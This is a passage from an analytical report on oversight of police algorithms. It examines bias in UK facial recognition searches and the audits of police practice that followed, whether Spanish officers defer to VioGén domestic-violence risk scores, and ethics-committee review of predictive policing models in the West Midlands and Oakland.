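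The safer, higher threshold lasted only weeks by either account. Wilding and Boffey report that the reversal came a month after the increase. The inspectorate describes a shorter gap. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the NPCC told chief constables about the changes in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

The forces had reason to complain. They were running about 250,000 searches a year, so the higher threshold meant that nearly 9,000 more searches a month returned no possible matches. Some of the missing candidates would have been the right person. But the 56% and 14% are the shares of searches that returned any possible match, right or wrong, so they don't measure how many good leads the police lost.

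In the laboratory's test, raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by about seven percentage points, but the number of police searches that returned possible matches fell by three quarters. Most of the lost searches may have been returning only the wrong people, or pictures from street cameras may be so poor that even the right person scores low. The inspectorate found that both false and successful matches fell, which fits either explanation. To choose between them, the forces would have needed records of what became of each lead, which the inspectorate later found they often lacked.

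The best argument for the lower threshold is that a candidate is only a lead, and that two people check it before anyone acts. But when the NPCC gave up the higher threshold, it had a measurement of how much that threshold reduced bias, and it is not clear that it had one for the human checks it relied on instead. Pete Fussey, who observed the Met's live trials, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

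The NPCC could also have looked for a compromise. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need tuning to picture quality. For example, police could have kept the higher setting for clear pictures and allowed the lower one for poor pictures in serious cases, with a supervisor confirming the corroboration.

New software is meant to be the lasting remedy. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the laboratory tested a version from 2020, which Cognitec had since updated several times. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says that police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to start operational tests in early 2026. The trial was still going on in November 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial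 recognition searches, watchdog warns*. As it did with the old software, the Home Office gives an assurance that trained operators will make their own decisions.

### Who knew about the bias

The public found out on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after the police chiefs did. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had faulted a force for never checking whether its software was biased. This time the police knew the answer but didn't tell the people who were supposed to supervise them.

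The ICO heard about the failures only in the week before publication. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who hold forces to account locally, were no better informed. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) complained on their behalf in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the police had not told the affected communities or "leading sector stakeholders" about the failures. They found no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed this to luck.

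It is less clear when Webster, the biometrics commissioner, found out. He told Wilding and Boffey that he noted the published findings "with interest" and that meaningful oversight requires timely publication of research. This reads like a polite complaint from someone the Home Office had not kept informed.

Because of this silence, the ICO completed its first audit of police facial recognition without knowing that the national database's software was biased. The audit, published in August 2025, covered live and retrospective use by the South Wales and Gwent forces. Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* says the ICO was "encouraged" and reported a high level of assurance about the forces' procedures. The NPCC had told chief constables about the threshold changes nine months earlier.

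Webster's predecessors had similar trouble. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Alastair MacGregor, an earlier biometrics commissioner, asked to be kept informed about police plans for face searches. Three months later, at a meeting of police chiefs, he learned that the database already held 12 million custody images and that its face search had gone live five days before. His remit then covered only DNA and fingerprints, so he could do little more than write a worried letter to the chief constable chairing the meeting. His successor, Paul Wiles, warned in 2017 that the uneven quality of the images could lead to wrongful allegations.

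### What the inspectors found in 2026

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches. In March and April 2026 inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces (the Met, the British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey). The inspectorate published its 58-page report that November.

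The most important finding was about the investigators, who take over from the trained operator and are supposed to look for corroboration. Some did not know that a match was only intelligence. Others didn't always make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers "relied too heavily" on a match and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

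Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of the search, but less experienced ones often did not and were more likely to ask for one. Much of the available training is for the operators who use the database, so investigators, who have the last chance to catch an error, may have had little or none. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary from the inspectorate HMICFRS, therefore singles out investigators as needing better guidance and training.

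The inspectors could not say how common these failures are, because seven forces are a small sample and "some investigators" could mean 5% or 50%. But the finding disproves the Home Office's December 2025 statement that users and investigators always seek corroboration.

Forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used facial searches, and generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance. Two forces each made more than 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Force size explains part of this difference, but the inspectorate also found that practices varied between forces. There was a similar gap in 2023–24, when the Met searched 31,078 pictures and South Wales Police 1,727, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025).

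Forces are supposed to review their own work by auditing 1% of their search records. LBC gives the NPCC's figures for how they did:

| Result | Forces |
| --- | --- |
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent an incomplete return or none | 22 |

These add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so only 12 demonstrably followed the rules. The rules require a force with 1,000 searches a year to check only ten. If its officers mishandled one search in 20, a random sample of ten would include no mishandled searches about 60% of the time.

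The inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to NPCC documents, forces had by November 2025 reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though weaknesses in their record-keeping make this less reassuring. Big Brother Watch responded to the inspection by citing two wrongful arrests after facial recognition, those of a man whom police held for nine hours and a roofer who ended up in court. Its statement does not link either case to the bias.

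A single case could hardly establish that biased software leads to wrongful arrests. An arrest file can show that the software returned the wrong person and that officers believed it, but the same thing might have happened with unbiased software. Someone would have to compare how often false matches end in arrest for people of different groups. This requires a record of every search, the candidates, the operator's decision and the outcome, together with the age, sex and ethnicity of the people involved. Forces could start keeping such records now, but they can't recreate missing records of past searches.

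Most of the 16 recommendations have deadlines in 2027. By the end of June, every force should have a policy on retrospective searches, the College of Policing should have reviewed its training, and national bodies should have reviewed the audit rules. By December, the NPCC should have decided what information forces must collect about their searches and the results. The inspectorate also called for an independent oversight framework for all police facial recognition, a week after the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out the government's plans for a new oversight body.

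Better data on outcomes would help an auditor, but neither the inspectorate's summary nor Biometric Update's account of the recommendations mentions planting false matches to test operators and investigators. For such a test, an auditor could use pictures of volunteers who have no custody photograph in the database, as the laboratory did. Any match an operator confirmed would then be an error, and the auditor would have to stop the investigation before it reached a real person.

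### What database users remembered

The Home Office published a survey of database users alongside the inspection. Nearly two thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but Biometric Update also reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

These answers cast doubt on the Home Office's response to the bias. In December 2025 it said that police had reissued their training and guidance to remind users of the manual safeguards, but the answers suggest that sending out guidance is not enough to make people remember it.

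Only 779 people replied to the survey, or 13% of those eligible. The true share of users who couldn't recall any training could be anywhere from about 8%, if every non-respondent remembered some, to about 95%, if none did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone isn't enough to work out where in that range the true share falls. People who replied may know more about facial recognition than their colleagues, in which case the survey understates the problem. It also relied on people's own accounts of what they knew and remembered, which are a poor substitute for watching them judge matches.

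### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO decided in 2025 to examine police facial recognition. By August 2026 it had completed five audits, one each of Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester, and one of South Wales and Gwent together. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* describes a "mixed picture". Forces had generally identified a lawful basis for using the technology and took care not to use too much data in live deployments. They did worse on retrospective searches than on live ones.

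The five audits produced 107 recommendations. Forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. West Yorkshire received a "reasonable" rating for both live and retrospective use. Greater Manchester received "reasonable" for live use but only "limited" for retrospective searches, because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. Greater Manchester made 5,290 searches of that database in 2023–24.

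Another force had exceeded the time limit for keeping custody images of people who had not been charged or convicted. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, recalls that 170 months ago a High Court judge gave the Met "months rather than years" to fix its policy on such images. Sampson now sits on the board of Facewatch, a facial recognition company, but here he criticises the police for keeping too much. When the police keep an image they should have deleted, the person in it is at risk of a false match in every search.

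The audit of the Met followed in November 2026, with 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, Biometric Update reports. All three urgent recommendations, and another 11 that the ICO marked as high priority, concerned retrospective searches. The Met's data protection officer appeared "detached" from the oversight of these searches. Staff said they used the national database only when the Met's own search system found nothing, but the force had documented this process poorly and its register of information did not list the database separately. The ICO also couldn't confirm that investigators deleted their search images on time.

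Even so, the Met got a "reasonable" rating for both uses. The rating is for having procedures in place to support compliance with data protection law, so a force can get it even if its operators accept most of the wrong candidates they see.

These audits were consensual. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that the ICO agreed the scope of the first one with the two forces beforehand. In West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester, auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. This is a good way to discover that a force has no policy, that nobody is in charge or that images are piling up. Cooperation also helps because staff may speak more freely and forces are more likely to accept the recommendations.

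The method is much weaker at showing how staff behave when no auditor is there. A demonstration shows how an operator handles a search while being watched, and interviews show what she knows she should do. An auditor who agrees the scope in advance may also miss a problem that only the force knows about.

The audits also don't show how accurate the systems are. The ICO told forces to check that their systems are accurate but did not publish error rates of its own. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) cites research in which 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police facial recognition, more than named training or safeguards against bias.

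### How independent the three auditors were

The three organisations had different relationships with the Home Office, which bought the biased software, and with the police, who used it.

| | National Physical Laboratory | HMICFRS | ICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who started the work | Home Office | Home Secretary | ICO |
| What it examined | The software | Police practice | Data protection |
| Who published the findings | Home Office | HMICFRS | ICO, as summaries |
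| Can it compel a change? | No | No | Yes, under data protection law |

The laboratory was working for the buyer of the product it tested. There is no sign that this softened the results, which embarrassed the Home Office and were detailed enough for outsiders to check the department's claims against them. The problem was the delay in publishing them. The final report is dated October 2025 and came out within weeks, but the police had acted on its main finding a year earlier and then reversed that decision. If the laboratory had been free to publish its first results, the police would have found it much harder to reverse the decision quietly.

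It eventually came out in an announcement about expanding the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

The inspectorate controlled the timing and content of its report but did not choose the assignment. The Home Secretary can require an inspection at any time, as Cambridgeshire PCC's *HMICFRS overview* (2026) explains. The remit covered how police forces and the National Crime Agency use the searches, so the department's decision to buy the software and keep it in service was not the main subject. The inspectorate had also urged forces in an earlier report to make more use of retrospective searches, which gave it a position to defend. It criticised them anyway, but still suggested that forces might be missing some of the technology's potential. A reviewer without that history might have asked first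 whether forces should run fewer searches.

The ICO had the most freedom, because it chose the subject itself and can enforce the law. In August 2026 it issued the Met with an enforcement notice over data protection failures. On the national database, it has so far relied on persuasion. It raised its concerns with the Home Office and the NPCC, which responded with training, reporting and equality assessments. It is monitoring cases of harm from false matches, though only those that somebody notices and reports, and has reserved the right to act.

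The ICO's experience in 2025 also shows that legal independence is of limited use to a regulator that doesn't know what to ask for. Webster has suggested that the Home Office work out how to give regulators research findings and warnings of bias promptly. If the Home Office had done so in September 2024, the ICO could have asked South Wales and Gwent about the threshold during its first audit.

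## VioGén in Spain, a risk score that officers rarely change

Since July 2007, Spanish police have used the Interior Ministry's VioGén system to decide how closely to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Critics have long said that officers leave about 95% of its risk scores unchanged, whereas British auditors have no figure for how often officers reject a wrong face match. If many of VioGén's scores are too low, women are going home without the protection they need, but if the scores are mostly right, officers should usually leave them alone.

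### From a questionnaire to a level of protection

After a woman reports violence, or the police learn of it in some other way, an officer fills in a questionnaire. The 2019 version had 35 yes-or-no items, such as whether the man had used a weapon or shown controlling behaviour. The current rules, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), require an officer, never the victim, to complete the form. The officer should try to check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents.

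The software adds up a fixed weight for each risk factor present, and the total determines the risk level. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the thresholds for an earlier version of the form. Totals ranged from 0 to about 77, with medium risk starting above 21.9, high risk above 34.7 and extreme risk above 45.3. The designers wanted few dangerous cases in the lowest category, but they also matched the levels to the resources police had for protection, so a low rating partly means that other women needed those resources more.

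A second calculation estimates the risk of homicide. If that risk is high, the software marks the case as of "special relevance" and recommends that the court order a further expert assessment.

Each level carries compulsory police measures, in addition to those for the levels below it. The table gives the main ones.

| Level | Main measures added | Next routine assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
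| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home, work and children's schools | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random surveillance of the man, request for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Few women are rated at high or extreme risk. Of 69,469 active cases in 2021, 42% were rated low risk, 12% medium and 0.8% high, and about 14 women were rated at extreme risk. Another 45% were rated "unappreciated" risk, a category the ministry has since abolished.

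### Officers can raise a score but not lower it

According to the Ministerio del Interior, officers make the final decision and may agree or disagree with the system. But the ministry's detailed rules don't let them lower the risk level. They can only raise it, at the first or any later assessment, if they have signs of danger that the questionnaire doesn't capture. Eticas described the same restriction in 2022.

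This makes sense if failing to protect a woman is much worse than protecting her unnecessarily. But unnecessary protection uses up patrols that another woman may need, and officers who spot a score that is too high have to wait for a later assessment to lower it.

Officers may complete VioGén's first questionnaire as many times as necessary before sending the file to court, for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the file. This lets them update the form when a witness corrects a mistake, but an officer who disagrees with a score could also change answers until the level looks right. An auditor would need every version of the form to check for this, because a count of official overrides would miss it.

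Officers also have a reason not to raise a level, because moving a woman from low to medium creates compulsory work for colleagues.

Individual case histories are a poor guide to how often officers wrongly leave a score alone.

Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a press report on the case of Lobna Hemid. In 2022 VioGén rated her as low risk, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The case shows how much can depend on one score. Whether the officer should have raised the score depends on what the police knew that night. Roughly 29,000 other women had a low rating in 2021.

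### Where the 95% comes from

Eticas takes the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also traces it to "a 2014 study". Eticas doesn't give the exact period the data covers, but it must fall between 2007, when VioGén started, and 2014. Eticas also describes the figure in two ways. In most places it says that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, but in one it says that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. The second claim is very different, because an officer who changes one score in 20 would count as someone who alters scores.

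Even "95% of cases" is ambiguous, because police assess the same woman repeatedly. Suppose each case had one first assessment and four routine follow-ups, and officers raised a quarter of the first scores and none of the later ones. They would have left 95% of all scores unchanged, but only 75% of those that decided a woman's initial protection.

The figure also dates from 2014. The ministry has since introduced a new questionnaire, in 2019, and a new platform, VioGén-2, in 2024, so the figure does not measure what officers do now.

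Eticas concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. A Spanish law of 2015 requires arrangements for supervising and auditing fully automated decisions by public bodies, but VioGén falls outside that rule as long as the officer officially decides. Eticas may be right that such a system should have an independent audit anyway, but a low override rate can't establish that officers have stopped using their own judgment.

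### Telling deference from justified agreement

Officers fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the score is hardly independent of their own judgment. An officer who believes that a woman is in little danger will probably record fewer risk factors, get a low score and agree with it. Agreement would therefore probably be high even if no officer ever deferred to the software. Officers are also supposed to raise a score only for reasons outside the questionnaire, which lowers the override rate further.

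Police records of later attacks are an imperfect test of whether officers were right to keep or change a score. If many women whose scores were left alone suffered further attacks, those scores were too low, but protection also affects the outcome. If an officer raises a woman to medium risk and the patrols deter her former husband, the records will show a raised score and no attack, as if the officer had been too cautious. The records also omit attacks that women don't report.

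A better test would use old case files with known outcomes. Officers would first record their own judgement of the danger. Some would then see the real risk level, others would see one that was deliberately too low, and a control group would see none. All of them would then make a final decision. If officers who had judged a woman to be at high risk changed their rating to low after seeing a false low score, they would be deferring to the score. If they kept to their judgement, their agreement with real scores would be more reassuring. Files can't reproduce an interview with a frightened woman, so the results would still need checking against live cases.

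The ministry could make one such check with data it already has. On the earlier questionnaire, a woman who scored 21.8 was rated low risk and one who scored 22 was rated medium risk, although they were in almost the same danger. Officers who judged cases for themselves should have raised the risk level more often for women just below the line than for women who scored 10. If they raised it equally often for both groups, they were probably accepting the level the questionnaire assigned. The ministry could also compare later attacks on women just above and just below the line, which would help to show how much the extra protection achieves.

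Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied more on the automatic score during the pandemic, when they were busier. Busier officers may have deferred to the score, but lockdowns may also have changed the cases that reached the police.

### Officers who trust advice that fits

Human checks can also fail in ways other than automation bias. In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a mock system that predicted how offenders would flee. About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), giving 294 responses.

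In each scenario, the officer chose between two places to intercept the offenders. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place fitted their professional intuition. After the robbery, for example, it was the one near the highway, because officers expected robbers to escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either the intuitive place or the other one, and gave a short explanation in about half of the responses. Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

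| Advice | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against the officer's intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

After statistical adjustment, officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more when it matched their intuition. Explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already thought. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because their main analysis links intuition to trust and trust to behaviour without directly comparing how often officers followed confirming and contradicting advice. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following advice by about 28%, so a difference of 0.4 points would raise them by only about 10%. If 60% of officers followed contradicting advice, the extra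 trust alone would bring the figure for confirming advice to about 62%. Officers also scored contradicting advice above the midpoint of 4, so they did not simply dismiss it.

The researchers left out a group that had received no recommendation, because it didn't help to test their hypotheses. That group could have shown how many officers changed their minds because of the advice. Neither place was objectively correct, so the experiment also can't show how many errors officers would catch.

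Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found similar results in an earlier experiment. According to Selten and colleagues' summary, algorithmic advice didn't override people's stereotypes, and people were more likely to trust advice that matched those stereotypes. The summary mentions only "decision makers", so it doesn't show whether the result holds for civil servants in particular.

An officer who agrees selectively in this way catches wrong scores that conflict with his beliefs but misses those that fit them, while an officer with automation bias misses both. If the selective officer thinks that women of a certain background exaggerate, he will question a high score for one of them and accept a low one. He might override scores as often as an officer with automation bias, but his mistakes would fall more heavily on one group of women.

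Automation bias and selective agreement also need different remedies. Showing officers examples of the system's failures may reduce automation bias, but it could give a prejudiced officer more excuses to reject scores he dislikes. To counter selective agreement, a second officer should assess the woman without knowing the first officer's answers.

Later research has looked more at explanations than at prior beliefs. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested written, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing advice on retired police officers and members of the public. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, say the aim is to avoid both stubbornly rejecting advice and complacently accepting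 it. Neither work repeats the comparison between intuitive and unwelcome advice, so the evidence for that finding is still limited.

### What Eticas found without access

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. Eticas offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free. Officials liked the suggestion but didn't act on it, and they never gave Eticas the data used to build and validate the system. So in 2021 Eticas began an audit from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of women who have survived partner violence.

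Researchers interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their risk level. Some had answered the questions in shock, straight after an attack. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another said police in one city told her to go back to her country, but police in a second city took her complaint and VioGén rated her high risk.

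These accounts reveal a weakness that a test of the software would miss. If an officer dismisses or misunderstands a woman, the score will be wrong for reasons that officer is unlikely to notice. Eticas acknowledges that the sample, which came from Ana Bella's network, doesn't represent all victims, so it can show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

Eticas based its figures on a public list of women killed by partners or former partners. It narrowed the list to 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had gone to the police in regions that use VioGén. Of these, 55 had received a protection order and 71 had not. Eticas counted the 71 as errors by VioGén, assuming that the system had rated their risk as low or not of concern. But judges grant protection orders, and the list didn't include VioGén's scores, so a judge may have refused an order to a woman with a high score.

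The most striking claim in Eticas's audit is that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Its evidence is that, among the women killed, 48 of 100 with children had a protection order, compared with six of 21 without. But Eticas admits elsewhere that its data reflect judges' decisions as well as the algorithm, and with such small numbers, a gap this large would arise by chance more than 10% of the time.

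A list of women who died can't show how many the system saved either. Imagine 100 women whose partners would kill them without protection. VioGén identifies 80 of them, and protection saves 50 of those 80. The other 30 die despite protection, and the 20 women VioGén missed also die. An auditor who saw only these 50 deaths would conclude that the system had identified 60% of the women in danger (30 of 50), when it had identified 80%.

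Eticas also found that 73% of the women killed in these regions had never reported their partner to the police. VioGén can't score a woman the police don't know about, so this figure is mainly a reason to make reporting easier. An auditor can learn little from it about the scores or the officers who review them.

Some of the audit's other claims are overstated. Eticas writes that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the police can afford, and that budget cuts therefore directly reduce women's chances of protection. Resources did influence the thresholds, but a budget cut wouldn't change anyone's score unless the ministry then moved the thresholds. The share of active cases at medium risk or above also rose from about 6% to 13% between 2015 and 2021, which suggests there was no strict cap.

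### The developers' studies and the ministry's position

People who helped build VioGén, or who have ties to the ministry or the police, have done most of the research on it. They had the data that Eticas wanted. One study took 3,907 women who entered the system in autumn 2015 and followed them until the end of April 2016. The researchers built their model on 60% of the cases and tested it on the other 40%, which is a sensible way to avoid overstating how well it works.

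The developers reported in 2020 that the homicide scale identified 84% of the cases that ended in homicide and correctly cleared 60% of the others. In their sample, 19% of the cases it flagged were homicides. That share depends on how common homicides were in the sample, and these figures imply that they made up about one case in ten. By contrast, Spain recorded 70,723 police reports of partner violence and 21 killings in the first half of 2021. If the scale performed equally well on all those reports, it would flag about 28,000 cases, of which at most about 18 would end in homicide.

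A flag can still justify a closer look, but officers who see so many false alarms may learn to ignore the flags. A study of predictive accuracy can't show whether they do. The developers would have to compare the automatic levels with the officers' final decisions, and the results that Eticas reports from the developers' studies don't include that comparison.

The ministry has consistently presented the score as an aid to human judgement. Its police guide, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020), calls the assessment a professional estimate that helps officers decide, and rejects the idea that it predicts the future. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it used a "simple algorithm" which gave more weight to factors linked to repeat violence. He declined to disclose the exact formula.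 The 2025 rules add that the system doesn't use machine learning and that its thresholds don't change as it operates. These rules address the fear that VioGén might alter its own criteria unnoticed, but they don't establish how well officers review the scores.

### What changed in 2025

VioGén-2 replaced the old platform in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect the following summer, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). Two of its changes address problems that Eticas had raised.

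The ministry abolished the "unappreciated" level, which had covered almost half of active cases in 2021. It accepted that the name was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks some of these women later suffered. Women at that level now count as low risk, which is more honest, but renaming a level doesn't protect anyone. A low-risk woman without court measures may wait up to 90 days for her next routine assessment.

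Police must also tell each woman her risk level, the main reasons for it and the dangers she faces, and keep proof that they did so. This could improve human review of the score more than a new algorithm would, because the woman often knows things the officer doesn't. If she hears that her risk is low because the police recorded no threats, she can tell them about any they missed. The rule will help only if she feels able to object and the officer listens.

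The ministry kept the rule that officers may only raise a score. It also made the official who runs VioGén responsible for supervising the changes, and the central office that manages the system receives the reports on homicides. In those cases, an outsider would most want to know what the officer saw and why the level did not change. The system is still expanding. The *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (2026), in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, records that the ministry agreed in January 2026 to bring in units from the Extremadura region.

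### Access without independence, and independence without access

The developers could follow thousands of women over time, while Eticas had to infer VioGén's errors from a list of deaths. The developers' studies are therefore far better evidence of VioGén's accuracy. But the developers chose which questions to ask about their own system, and other researchers need the ministry's permission to check the findings.

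Eticas could choose its own questions and publish an embarrassing report. It listened to women who had gone through the system, and says the ministry had never consulted them about the design. But Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in finding that more are needed. Without the ministry's data, it also sometimes claimed more than its evidence could support. An outside auditor with access to the scores might well have dropped the claim about women without children.

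The ministry has a good reason to restrict access to its records, since a violent man could use a leak to find his former partner. To study the human check, an auditor would need the automatic level, every version of the questionnaire, the officer's final level, the protection given and any later reports of violence, but not names or addresses. The ministry could let the auditor analyse these records on its premises and remove from the published report only the details that might identify a woman.

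## Review before use by the West Midlands ethics committee and Oakland's privacy commission

VioGén had been running for 11 years when Eticas first asked to audit it. Police can drop a system more easily before they depend on it, and two local bodies try to catch bad systems at that stage. Both are made up of volunteers and can only advise. In the West Midlands of England, the committee advises the chief constable on models that the force's own data scientists build. In Oakland, California, the commission advises the elected city council, which must approve surveillance technology in a public vote before the police use it.

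### Who sits on them

West Midlands Police set up its Data Analytics Lab in 2018. A year later the area's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee to examine the lab's work. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first specialist committee of its kind in British policing. Its members include academics in law, computer science and philosophy, lay people, and representatives of the police and the commissioner. The commissioner appointed the chair, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, and provides the secretariat. The committee has no budget, powers or independent existence.

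Oakland's privacy commission spent 18 months drafting the surveillance ordinance it works under, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large seat and one for the mayor. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists two of them as vacant. In June 2026 only five commissioners voted, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission's Agenda* (2026). Politicians who dislike such a body could leave its seats empty instead of abolishing it.

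| | West Midlands committee | Oakland commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Unpaid experts and lay people, plus police and commissioner's staff | Unpaid representatives of districts, council and mayor |
| What it receives | Briefing papers and presentations | Impact reports, draft use policies, annual reports |
| Meetings | Private, with most papers and minutes published | Public |
| Who decides | Chief constable | City council |
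| After approval | No fixed date for return | Yearly report from the department |

### From the laboratory to the chief constable

A West Midlands proposal can reach the committee while it is still only an idea. The data scientists write a briefing paper and present it, with a senior officer to explain how the police would use the tool. Members question the presenters and then deliberate without them. The committee can advise approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection, or it can ask for more information. If the police have already acted on a project's findings, the committee can also advise them to continue or change course. The lab considers the advice and often returns with an update. The chief constable makes the final decision.

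On 1 July 2020, the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee had eight projects to discuss in two and a half hours, or less than 20 minutes for each, according to its *Minutes and Advice* (2020). It approved none outright. It advised minor amendments to one, major amendments to two and the rejection of one, and asked for more information on three. The lab had already abandoned the eighth, an attempt to predict violence from reports of community tension, because it found no usable link between the two.

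Members of the West Midlands committee asked good questions. When they reviewed a model that forecasts knife crime by area, they asked whether police would use the forecasts to justify section 60 orders, which let officers search people without suspicion, and whether police would learn anything new from it. But they recognised that they were seeing too many similar projects, and asked the force to evaluate a smaller number in detail. They also asked to see the legal advice and data protection assessment for every project.

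Outsiders can check the force's figures in the published papers, which is unusual in this field. But the police have some influence over the minutes. Lab staff can propose corrections, and one interviewee from the lab or the police told Oswald and colleagues about having to "rewrite or not accept" a meeting's outcomes because the wording was inaccurate. It is reasonable to correct factual mistakes, but an independent body should have the final say on its own advice.

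### The model for predicting serious violence

The project the committee rejected that day came from the National Data Analytics Solution, which West Midlands Police led for several forces with Home Office money. West Midlands Police's *Briefing Note* (2019) describes the original plan for a model that would score everyone known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife.

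The developers believed that 54% of the people the model picked out as high risk in the West Midlands, and 74% in West Yorkshire, would go on to commit such an offence. This share is the model's precision. An interviewee from either the lab or the police recalled that the committee kept saying 54% wasn't good enough. The project team then reported a flaw in the code. In West Midlands Police's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2020), the team withdrew both figures and said the true precision was "significantly lower".

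The team fixed the flaw and made the model's task easier by having it predict whether someone would commit any serious violence, rather than a first offence or one involving a weapon. Even then, its precision was 38% at best, according to *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022).

Only about 1.9% of the roughly 400,000 people in the data were serious violent offenders, so the people the model flagged were about 20 times as likely as average to be violent. But 62 of every 100 people flagged would still have been flagged wrongly. The easier question also made the answer less useful, because police had already dealt with many of the people at the top of the list and often tried to prevent them from becoming violent.

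For a different model, the committee had asked the team to state how many people the model would flag, how many of those it would flag wrongly and how many offenders it would miss. The serious-violence model does badly on these measures. The team suggested a longer list of 2,000 people at "elevated risk", at least 600 of whom would commit serious violence within two years, so up to 1,400 would be listed wrongly. If 1.9% of 400,000 people are serious offenders, or about 7,600, the list could miss about 7,000 of them.

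The team proposed using this longer list to refine the force's existing list from Project Guardian, a police operation against knife crime that selected people for intervention by its own criteria. The team reconstructed a Guardian list of 65 people from old data and checked which of them the model also rated as being at elevated risk.

| | People | Later committed serious violence | Used a knife |
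| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Not flagged by the model | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |
| Whole Guardian list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |

The model may have helped a little, but 65 people are too few to tell. Even if it added nothing to the force's own judgement, a gap like that between 45% and 31% would arise by chance more than 20% of the time. If officers had concentrated on the 29 people the model flagged, they would have focused less on 11 of the 24 who became violent. The team called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready for use.

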